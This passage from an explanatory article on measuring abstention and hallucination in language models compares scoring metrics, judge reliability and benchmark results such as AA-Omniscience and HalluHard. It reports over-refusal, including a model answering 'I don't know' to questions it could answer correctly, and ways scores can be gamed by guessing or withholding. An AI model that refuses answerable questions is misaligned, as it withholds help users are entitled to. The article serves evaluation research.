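All three judges had an accuracy of 0.88 or 0.89, and Kirichenko and colleagues chose the smallest for its low cost and high sensitivity. The choice suits a benchmark that mainly measures missed abstentions. But the smallest judge is the worst of the three for measuring over-refusal, because it would give an over-refusal rate of about 9% to a model that never declined an answerable question, while GPT-4o would give about 2%.

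These figures do not hold for every dataset in the benchmark. With a sensitivity of 0.83, a model that always abstained would score about 83%, yet some models came close to 100% on one set of unknowable questions. The judge must therefore detect abstention better on that set than it does on average. Its accuracy may also change when an intervention changes how the model phrases its responses, so a tester should check the judge separately on responses from before and after the intervention.

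The corrected rate is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and those come from responses that people have graded. For the 12% example, with 1,000 test responses, the approximate 95% margins of error are:

| Human-graded refusals | Human-graded other responses | Margin on the corrected 8.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | ±5.5 points |
| 100 | 200 | ±4.1 points |
| 100 | 800 | ±2.9 points |

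Kirichenko and colleagues tested their judges on a sample roughly the size of the one in the first row. They had 300 human-graded responses and used half to develop the judge. Most of the effort has to go into responses that aren't refusals, because these make up most of the test and a small error in specificity affects them all.

Grading 900 responses by hand, though, is almost as much work as grading the whole test. The formula is most useful when one judge will grade many thousands of similar responses. For a single test of 1,000, people can do less grading by reading all 120 responses that the judge flagged and a random 200 of the other 880. They can count the false alarms exactly and estimate the missed refusals from the sample. These 320 readings give a margin of error of about 2 points.

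### Recording confidence and explanations

A common objection to these labels is that they discard expressed uncertainty. A wrong name is labelled "wrong" whether the model presents it as certain or with only 20% confidence, even though the low confidence warns the user that the name may be wrong.

The objection is right about what the label leaves out, but the remedy is to record confidence separately rather than change the label. Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, but the models consistently overstated their confidence, so a tester can't take what they say about it literally. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) separates confidence from the label by telling its judge to ignore linguistic cues and to treat even a random guess as an attempt. The tester can then compare the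 recorded confidence with the grades, which would be circular if hedges had helped to decide the grades.

The bare label also leaves out the explanation that follows an abstention. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), which trains a small model to decline and explain why, grades this explanation too. One example problem gives an equation for *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A response that declines because *y* is undefined gets full credit, while one that declines over something inessential counts as an abstention with an incorrect explanation.

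Each unanswerable question has a reference explanation. The judge receives a rewritten question, which asks why the original can't be answered, and decides whether the model's explanation and the reference give the same reason. This exposes large differences between models that decline about equally often:

| Model | Declined | Declined with a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 2.3% |
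| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Some of the gap may come from the required format. A model has to put "I don't know" in a box, and the judge takes the explanation from a fixed part of the response, such as the text after the box. A model that gives its explanation earlier could score zero, which might account for some of Llama's result.

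The choice of judge matters even more. Liang and colleagues used a strict 3-billion-parameter judge during training and OpenAI's o4-mini for the final evaluation. The two agreed on 75% of 821 explanations, compared with the 60% expected by chance given how often each marked an explanation correct. Of the 174 explanations in this set that came from a maths dataset, the strict judge accepted 35% and o4-mini accepted 88%. Liang and colleagues regard the strictness as useful in training because it makes undeserved rewards rare. But when judges differ this much, a published rate of correct explanations is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used. Human grades of a sample would help show which judge is more accurate.

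### Long answers

A long response can contain correct statements, false ones and admissions of ignorance, so no single label fits it. Few long responses decline to answer entirely, so an abstention rate that counts only complete abstentions would be close to zero for most models. It would also miss a response that properly withheld one dangerous detail. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more often on short questions than in HalluHard's long conversations.

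For legal, research and medical questions, HalluHard therefore grades claim by claim. After the model has answered an opening question and two follow-ups, the judging works as follows:

1. A language model extracts individual claims that have a citation attached, skipping expressions of uncertainty.
2. The judge searches the web in up to five rounds and opens full pages and PDFs, since a search result's short summary may omit the relevant passage.
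3. It selects the most relevant text, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It checks whether the claim is really an abstention, such as a statement that the model would need to consult the source. An abstention is not a hallucination.
5. For any other claim, it decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it fully supports the claim. Failing either test makes the claim a hallucination.

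The hallucination rate is the share of extracted, checkable claims that fail. The tests are strict. In the legal questions, a claim fails if a citation gives the wrong year or if the claim is only partly supported. The rates therefore include errors that some readers would forgive. They mostly concern the "wrong answer" outcome in the five-outcome table.

Two postgraduate students checked the method on more than 120 claims from ten responses, which took about ten hours. The judge matched their agreed labels 97.0% of the time on whether the source existed and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support, so some of these cases are hard for people too. Agreement rates can't be used in the correction formula because they don't show how many errors went in each direction.

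Coding responses get a single verdict, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same response. One invented package, import or function call makes the whole response a hallucination. The results from February 2026, for models released by the end of 2025, include:

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
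| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 70.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% | 61.8% | 80.1% |

The average mixes shares of claims with a share of whole responses, so the separate columns are more informative. Web search helped most on research and medical questions, but did not help GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions or Claude on coding. It also prevented invented sources better than it prevented unsupported claims. On research questions, search cut GPT-5.2-thinking's rate of faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still lacked support in the cited source.

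Under claim grading, a model that declines to answer, or leaves its riskiest statements without a citation, contributes fewer claims and may get a lower hallucination rate. Fan and colleagues grade five random claims per response so that long responses don't count for more than short ones, but this does not measure how much of the question each response covered. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, argues for measuring factual correctness, informativeness and answer coverage separately.

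One way to grade a response is to list in advance the points that a good response should cover. Suppose there are ten points. One response gets six right and three wrong, and says it doesn't know the last. Another gets two right and omits the other eight. A third of the first response's claims are false, while the second makes no false claims but gives the user only a third as many of the facts they needed. Counting each point as correct, wrong, openly withheld or silently omitted records both differences. It also shows whether the response told the user that something was missing.

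## Turning the counts into scores

After grading, the tester counts the outcomes and reduces them to scores. Most published scores need only three totals: correct answers (*c*), incorrect answers (*i*), which combine wrong answers and hallucinations, and responses with no definite answer (*a*). For the two models in the worked example, the totals over 1,000 questions are:

| | Correct (*c*) | Incorrect (*i*) | No definite answer (*a*) |
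|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 420 | 430 | 150 |
| Model B | 390 | 250 | 360 |

The scores differ mainly in how much an abstention is worth compared with a correct or incorrect answer. That value also determines how a developer could raise the score without improving the model.

### Scores based on correct answers

*Accuracy* is *c* divided by the number of questions, which gives 42% for A and 39% for B. An abstention scores zero, the same as an incorrect answer, so a developer can raise accuracy by making the model guess instead of abstaining.

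*Accuracy on answered questions* is *c*/(*c* + *i*), which is 49% for A and 61% for B. It leaves out abstentions, so a model can get close to 100% by answering only the few questions it is surest of.

SimpleQA's *F-score* is the harmonic mean of these two, a kind of average that stays low if either part is low. It simplifies to

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *a*)

which is 0.45 for A and 0.48 for B. The formula shows that an abstention costs half as much as an incorrect answer. That still leaves room for guessing. Suppose a model replaces one abstention with a guess that has probability *p* of being right. On average this adds 2*p* to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so the score rises whenever *p* is more than half the current score. Model A would gain by guessing whenever it was more than 23% sure. The lower a model's score, the less sure it needs to be, so the weakest models have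 the most to gain from guessing.

### Scores for the decision to abstain

Precision and recall usually describe how well a search finds relevant items. Here, they describe how well the model identifies questions it should decline.

*Abstention precision* is the share of declined questions that the model was right to decline. Model A declined 150 questions, of which 120 had no answer, so its precision is 80%. Model B was right to decline 240 of its 360, so its precision is 67%. *Abstention recall* is the share of should-abstain questions that the model declined, which is 30% for A and 60% for B. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, *abstention F1*, is 0.44 for A and 0.63 for B.

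Proper abstentions raise these scores but not accuracy. However, the scores don't depend on whether the answers are right. If all 420 of A's correct answers were false instead, its precision, recall and F1 would not change.

A program can also get a good F1 score by declining too much. One that always declines has a recall of 100% and, on this test, a precision of 40%, because 400 of the 1,000 questions have no answer. Its F1 is 0.57, which is higher than Model A's. If half the questions had no answer, its F1 would be 0.67.

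### Subtracting the incorrect answers

The *net score* is (*c* − *i*) divided by the number of questions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an incorrect one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0. A scores −0.01 and B scores +0.14.

The best-known version is the Omniscience Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the net score by 100, so A would get −1 and B would get +14. Its grader has a separate label for partially correct answers, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8, and these also earn 0. The company now calls the index "Net Score".

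If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. The next section covers other penalties.

This scoring discourages wild guessing, but a model that is often wrong can score higher by never answering. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They say this is rare in practice, since the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

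A more realistic problem is that withholding answers at random can raise a model's score. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, a net score of −51 on the 100-point scale. If its developers discarded half its answers at random, the score would rise to about −25, although the model's judgement would be no better. Random withholding lowers the score of any model that is right more often than wrong.

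### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Other scores measure an intervention directly, by checking what happened to each question. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, compare a model's responses before and after training:

- *Over-conservativeness* is the share of questions the old version got right that the new version declines.
- *Prudence* covers the questions that neither version gets right, and is the share of those that the new version declines.
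- The *honesty score* is the average of prudence and (1 − over-conservativeness).

An abstention therefore earns credit if the old version did not know the answer, and loses credit if it did. A program that always declines scores 0.5, and so does an untouched model that never declines.

The totals for A and B do not determine these scores. Suppose B declines everything A declined, plus 30 questions that A got right and 60 should-answer questions that A got wrong. Over-conservativeness is then 30/420, or 7%, prudence is 57% and the honesty score is 0.75. In the worked example's other scenario, where B declines 50 questions that A got right and learns 20 new answers, the honesty score is 0.72.

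The honesty score does not penalize a model for losing knowledge. If a new version gives a wrong answer to every question the old version got right and declines all the others, it still gets a perfect honesty score with no correct answers. Its over-conservativeness is 0% because it declined none of the known questions, and its prudence is 100% because it declined all the unknown ones.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, found another fault with an example of 100 questions. The starting model gets 50 right and 50 wrong, and two further versions come from training it:

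| | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.800 |
| Second version | 30 | 15 | 55 | 0.794 |

The second version gives as many correct answers as the first and fewer incorrect ones, so most users would prefer it, yet its honesty score is lower. It correctly answers five questions that the starting model did not, but declines five more of those the starting model answered correctly. The extra refusals count fully against it, while the prudence calculation excludes the new correct answers.

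Zhu and colleagues use the same example against several other scores. One is Rely, from work by Xu and colleagues, which is

answer rate × (1 − error rate) + (1 − answer rate) × accuracy

It gives the first version 0.550 and the second 0.548. The second version answers fewer questions, which shifts weight from its high value for avoiding errors (85%) to its low accuracy (30%).

The critique is weaker where Zhu and colleagues report that two scores used by Feng and colleagues also favour the first version. "Reliable accuracy" is accuracy on answered questions, and "effective reliability" is the net score. The published values are 0.80 and 0.78 for reliable accuracy, and 0.30 and 0.25 for effective reliability. They can be reproduced only by counting an answer as correct when the starting model had got that question right. Calculated from each version's own answers, reliable accuracy is 0.60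 and 0.67, and effective reliability is 0.10 and 0.15, so both scores correctly favour the second version.

Zhu and colleagues wanted a single score that balances honesty and helpfulness without any setting for the tester to choose. Their *Truthful Helpfulness Score* (THS) starts from a graph with the share of correct answers on one axis and the share of incorrect answers on the other. A line runs from the origin through the starting model. If the new model has a better ratio of correct to incorrect answers, it falls below this line, and the score is positive. The score is the area of the triangle formed by the origin and the two models, divided by the largest area possible. In algebra, with 1 for the starting model and 2 for the new one, and *c* and *i* as shares of all questions, this reduces to

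THS = *c*₂ − *i*₂ × (*c*₁ / *i*₁)

The penalty for an incorrect answer is the starting model's ratio of correct to incorrect answers. Model A, the starting model, got 420 right and 430 wrong, so the penalty is 420 / 430 ≈ 0.98 points and Model B's score is 0.39 − 0.25 × 0.98 = +0.15.

Unlike the net score, this score doesn't reward random withholding. If the starting model discards half its answers by coin toss, *c* and *i* both halve, and the score stays at 0. A model that always declines also scores 0.

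But this score still weighs errors against correct answers, and the starting model now sets the weight. Llama 3 8B got 66.8% right and 33.1% wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so an error there counts as much as 2.0 correct answers. Llama 2 7B got 29.3% right and 70.7% wrong on Natural Questions, so an error there counts as much as only 0.41 correct answers. Users of the weaker model have no obvious reason to mind errors less, and scores from the two tests are not comparable. A developer could also make an intervention look better by measuring it against a badly prompted starting model, because a lower starting ratio of correct to wrong answers gives errors less weight.

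The choice of score can change how large an improvement seems. After one kind of training, Llama 3 got 63.9% of the MMLU questions right and 21.6% wrong. After Zhu and colleagues' method, it got 53.3% right and 9.6% wrong. Their method leads by 34.0 to 20.4 on THS, but only by 43.7 to 42.3 on net score.

### Scoring probabilities

All of these scores look at the response a model gave. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, instead uses the probabilities that the model assigned to every option in a multiple-choice question, including "I don't know". The *Distributional Correctness Score* is

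(probability of the correct option − total probability of the incorrect options) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

Two models that each give the correct option a probability of 40% would have the same accuracy but could get different scores. A model that puts 59% on incorrect options and 1% on "I don't know" scores −0.19, while one that puts 21% on incorrect options and 39% on "I don't know" scores +0.12. Burns tested six models on 12 adapted benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model scored below zero.

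Abstaining with certainty scores 0, as with the net score. Under the standard version, a model that is 51% sure of an answer gets the best expected score by putting 100% on it, so the score does not encourage a model to report its true confidence. Burns says the score is not meant to elicit accurate probabilities. The score also requires access to the model's probabilities, and long free-form answers have no fixed list of options.

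### How the ranking depends on the score

Here are the main scores for the two models, next to a program that always declines:

| Score | Model A | Model B | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **42%** | 39% | 0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 49% | **61%** | undefined |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 0.45 | **0.48** | 0 |
| Over-refusal (lower is better) | **5%** | 20% | 100% |
| Hallucination (lower is better) | 70% | **40%** | 0% |
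| Abstention precision | **80%** | 67% | 40% |
| Abstention recall | 30% | **60%** | 100% |
| Abstention F1 | 0.44 | **0.63** | 0.57 |
| Net score | −0.01 | **+0.14** | 0 |
| THS, starting from A | 0 | **+0.15** | 0 |

Bold marks the better of the two models. A is better on accuracy, over-refusal and abstention precision, and B is better on the rest, so a developer could truthfully publish only the scores that favor the model they prefer. That B is better on more rows means little, because several of the scores are calculated from the same few counts. The program that always declines scores better than A on F1 and, very slightly, on net score.

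### Two denominators for the hallucination rate

In this table, the hallucination rate is the share of should-abstain questions to which the model gave a definite answer. Many benchmarks contain no such questions and define the rate differently, most often by one of two calculations that count every incorrect answer.

One hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by the number of questions, which gives 43% for A and 25% for B. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card uses this rate for SimpleQA. The other, which Artificial Analysis uses, is the number of errors divided by the number of responses that are not correct, *i*/(*i* + *a*), with any partial answers added to the denominator. It gives 74% for A and 41% for B.

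The two denominators can give very different impressions of a model. With the second, the system card's rates would rise from 40% to 89% for gpt-5-thinking and from 31% to 35% for gpt-5-thinking-nano. The larger model's rate would then be about two and a half times the smaller model's, even though it gave five times as many correct answers (55% against 11%).

Jackson and colleagues chose their denominator to show how likely a model is to answer incorrectly when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. The measure has the advantage of needing no separate test of the model's knowledge, because it treats every question the model failed to get right as one it lacked the knowledge to answer.

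That assumption fails when a model declines a question it could have answered. If A withheld 100 of its correct answers, it would still give 430 incorrect ones, but its hallucination rate would fall from 74% to 63%. Over-refusal therefore makes the model look more honest. Learning can make it look less honest. If A learned the answers to the 30 should-answer questions it had declined, and changed nothing else, its rate would rise to 78%. Even a model that got 98% of questions right would have a hallucination rate of 100% if it got the other 2% wrong.

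Dividing by all questions avoids both effects, but it doesn't distinguish a model that knows a lot from one that declines a lot, because either may have few errors.

### Changing the mix of questions

In the example, 40% of the 1,000 questions have no answer. That share is convenient for testing, but in many products it would be far lower. Suppose it is 5% and the models behave on each kind of question as before.

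Out of 1,000 questions, 950 now have an answer, and B declines 190 of them (20%). The other 50 have no answer, and B declines 30 of those (60%). Only 30 of its 220 refusals are proper abstentions, so its abstention precision has fallen from 67% to 14%. When a user sees "I don't know", the question had an answer about six times out of seven.

| | A, 40% unanswerable | B, 40% unanswerable | A, 5% unanswerable | B, 5% unanswerable |
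|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Abstention recall | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Abstention precision | 80% | 67% | 24% | 14% |
| Abstention F1 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Net score | −0.01 | +0.14 | +0.39 | +0.46 |

The models have not changed, but A now has the higher F1. The ranking switches when about 9% of the questions are unanswerable. The same effect occurs in screening for a rare disease, where even a good test produces more false alarms than real cases.

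Over-refusal and recall stay the same because each is a rate within one kind of question. A tester can therefore use a balanced test, which measures both rates efficiently, and then work out the precision for the mix that users are likely to send:

precision = *u* × recall / (*u* × recall + (1 − *u*) × over-refusal)

where *u* is the share of unanswerable questions. The result is only as good as the assumption that real questions are about as hard as the test questions. F1 scores from benchmarks with different mixes should not be compared at all.

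### Where current models stand on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience began in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short answer. The model has no web search and is told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Since every question has an answer, what the benchmark calls "hallucinations" would more precisely be called wrong answers.

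At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, although it was less accurate (36%) than Grok 4 and GPT-5 (both 39%). The hallucination rate was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the high ranking of Anthropic's models to low hallucination, and that of OpenAI's and xAI's models to high accuracy.

A low hallucination rate did not guarantee a good score either. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%. These figures imply that about 22% of its responses were incorrect, which gives an index of about −6. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems with search tools, where a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look the answer up.

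The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the resulting version 1.1, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Part of the question set is public, but this does not seem to have inflated the results. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows a correlation of 0.991 between scores on public and private questions, and an average difference of 0.2 points.

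Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the standings at the end of October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The table's shares of incorrect and remaining responses are calculated from the published figures, as are the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.1. Because the published figures are rounded, the calculated ones could be off by a point or two, and Fable's hallucination rate by about four.

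| Model | Net score | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, although out of 100 questions Fable gives 20 more correct answers than Argon and 20 more incorrect ones. Their scores are equal only because an incorrect answer subtracts exactly as much as a correct answer adds.

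Carbon shows a similar trade-off compared with Argon, Google's previous model. Its accuracy rose by 10 points, and its hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%. Since it gained many more correct answers than incorrect ones, its net score went up by 8.

Press reports have confused some of these figures. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes that rate to Carbon and gives its source as a 7 November update of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis gives 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. The 4.2% figure probably belongs to Argon, because the article also describes it as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, which fits Argon. Voss also writes that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", which would be a share of all questions, but the benchmark's rate is a share of the questions the model did not get right. The headline of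 Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon leads on net score, but Argon has the lower hallucination rate.

Claims that the most knowledgeable models hallucinate most need the same care. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the older version of the benchmark, at 57%. Artificial Analysis listed MiMo-V2.5-Pro and two versions of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rates, between 17% and 25%. So the most accurate model was not among the most cautious, though this ranking alone does not show how often it was wrong. Fable 5.1, a clearer case, has the highest accuracy on version 1.1 and gives an incorrect answer to roughly two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. Even so, only about a quarter of the answers it gives are incorrect (22 out of 90, ignoring partial answers).

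The instruction to answer only when confident probably affects all of these results. Some models may follow it more strictly than others, and the same model could have different rates in a product that uses a different instruction.

### What an abstention earns in KGHaluBench

A small credit for abstaining can matter a lot when comparing Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the two open models from *KGHaluBench* described earlier. Each matched the entity's description in 38.80% of responses, but Llama abstained far more often and hallucinated far less.

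Each question asks for an overview of something, such as an actor or an album, and for three specific facts. The grader first checks whether the overview matches the description. If it does, the grader awards one point for each correct fact, up to three. An overview of the wrong thing earns nothing, and an abstention earns one point. The total, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, is the benchmark's weighted accuracy.

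Llama's weighted accuracy is 28.89% and Gemma's is 19.54%, but practically the whole gap comes from points for abstaining rather than from Llama knowing more. Abstaining adds about 10.4 percentage points for Llama and 0.8 for Gemma. Of the facts that the grader checked, it marked 52.46% incorrect for Llama and 51.67% for Gemma. The published rates imply that correct facts earned Llama about 18.4% of all possible points and Gemma about 18.8%.

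Llama may deserve a better score, since "I don't know" is usually better for a user than a biography of the wrong person. But "accuracy" is a misleading name for a score that gives points for abstaining. A program that always abstained would score 33.3% before the adjustment for difficulty, which is higher than the weighted accuracy of six of the 25 models tested. One of those six, GPT-oss-20B, got well over half its points by abstaining.

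The benchmark calculates its hallucination rate for overviews with another denominator, the number of responses that did not abstain. Dividing by that number gives 43.64% for Llama and 60.21% for Gemma, compared with 30.00% and 58.67% of all responses.

### One composite score or several rates

Zhu and colleagues argue that one score should be enough to judge a model's quality, because several scores are hard to optimise at the same time. A developer choosing between ten versions of a model also needs a way to rank them, and if they are free to choose which score to use, they may be tempted to pick the one that makes their favourite look best. A composite also makes the simplest kind of cheating harder, since a model can't get the top net score by always guessing or always declining.

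However, a composite score hides its assumptions. Each one sets a penalty for errors, even THS, which was supposed to have no settings, and most also depend on the mix of questions. A single number also can't distinguish a model that knows more from one that makes fewer mistakes, as the tie between Fable 5.1 and Argon shows. The index from Jackson and colleagues therefore can't give the complete picture they claim of both how well a model answers and how well it recognises when not to.

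Artificial Analysis no longer uses only the net score when it combines AA-Omniscience with other tests. According to the machine-learning researcher Raschka, version 5.0 of the company's Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate). With these weights, Argon contributes about 9.6 points out of 15 and Fable 5.1 about 8.4, which breaks the tie in Argon's favour. The split still rewards useless models, because a program that declined every question would get 5 of the 15 points.

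The safest practice is to publish the counts for all five outcomes, separately for should-answer and should-abstain questions. Anyone can then calculate the score they want for the mix of questions they expect. If a decision requires one number, the tester should choose the score, the penalty for an error and the mix before seeing the results, and report over-refusal and hallucination alongside it. For Models A and B, that would mean reporting both the rise in net score from −0.01 to +0.14 and the rise in over-refusal from 5% to 20%.

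## Setting the cost of a wrong answer

The net score subtracts one point for each incorrect answer. That penalty may suit a quiz, but it is too low for medical advice. If evaluators make the penalty a variable, they can work out how sure a model should be before it answers, and which of two models is better at a given penalty.

### The answering rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an incorrect answer loses *L* points, where *L* is the *error penalty*. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

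*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer only when this average is above 0. Rearranging gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, or

*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

This is a version of the reject rule that Chow described in 1970. A tester who starts with a threshold *t* can calculate the matching penalty as *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

| Error penalty (*L*) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
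|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Accuracy sets the penalty for a wrong answer, *L*, to 0. A guess then never lowers the expected score, and raises it if there is any chance of being right. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so it loses points on average only if *L* is above 1/3.

Any answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, so abstaining is the best response whenever the penalty *L* is above 0. At *L* = 0, a hallucination scores the same as an abstention.

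A tester can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention *t* and an incorrect answer 0, the model should again answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. A reward of 0.75 for abstaining therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 3 for an incorrect answer. To convert an average score from the reward scale to the penalty scale, subtract *t* and divide by 1 − *t*.

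### Models A and B at different penalties

In the worked example, Model A gave 420 correct and 430 incorrect answers to 1,000 questions, and Model B gave 390 and 250. Their average scores per question are

A: 0.42 − 0.43*L*

B: 0.39 − 0.25*L*

B gives 30 fewer correct answers and 180 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 30/180, or 1/6, of the credit for a correct one.

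| Error penalty | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.42** | 0.39 | 0 |
| 1/6 | **0.35** | **0.35** | 0 |
| 1 | −0.01 | **0.14** | 0 |
| 3 | −0.87 | −0.36 | **0** |
| 9 | −3.45 | −1.86 | **0** |

At a penalty of 3, both models score below a program that always abstains. A model beats that program only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above *t*. This accuracy is 49% for A and 61% for B, so A's score falls below zero at a penalty of about 0.98 and B's at 1.56.

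These figures also depend on the mix of questions. If only 5% of questions had no answer, as in the earlier mix, B would beat A only at penalties above 0.43. At a penalty of 3, B would score +0.13 and A −0.15, so B would be worth using after all.

The calculation assumes that both models answer the same questions whatever the penalty, which is reasonable if the prompt doesn't state it. A model given the penalty could guess freely when it is 0 and abstain more often when it is 9.

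### How popular benchmarks grade abstention

Most well-known tests set the penalty for a wrong answer at 0. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* article that develops their 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten benchmarks used by four leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, which has multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix faults in real software and scores a wrong fix the same as an admission of uncertainty.

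The exception was WildBench, which has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply containing a hallucination.

Another of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that always gave a false answer with 0% stated confidence would score perfectly.

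The survey is small and covers the leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. The team chose them for their influence, and other tests do credit abstention. Still, a developer who wants to rank high on these leaderboards has little reason to make a model abstain. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, found the same grading in the older benchmarks MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

### The open-rubric experiment

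Kalai and colleagues propose adding error penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question. They call this an *open rubric*. In a closed rubric, the model isn't told how the tester will score its response.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each model with and without a simple filter against hallucination:

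1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the filter returns the first answer. If not, it abstains.

In the open-rubric runs, the question included the reward for abstaining and the matching threshold. When the penalty was 0, the instructions told the model never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the filter with one that picks the better of the two answers. Each cell in this table shows the average score without the filter, then with it.

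| Model | Closed, *L* = 0 | Open, *L* = 0 | Closed, *L* = 1 | Open, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The filter lowered every model's score under a closed rubric with no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the filter, even though it cut Gemini's errors from about 28% of questions to 9%. With open rubrics, the filter raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including 0, 1, 3 and 9. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, every model scored below zero without the filter, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

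The filter also helped under a closed rubric with a penalty of 1, so penalising errors was enough to make it worthwhile even when the model wasn't told about the penalty. Based on the published scores, the filter breaks even under closed rubrics at a penalty between about 0.2 and 0.5 for the four models. Stating the rubric matters most at a penalty of 0, where the improvement comes from a different filter that never abstains. The result shows that a system can adapt to the scoring when it knows the scoring, but doesn't show that one fixed filter improves every score.

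Stating the rubric also raised the models' scores when no filter was used. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess, so it had been responding "I don't know" to some questions it could get right.

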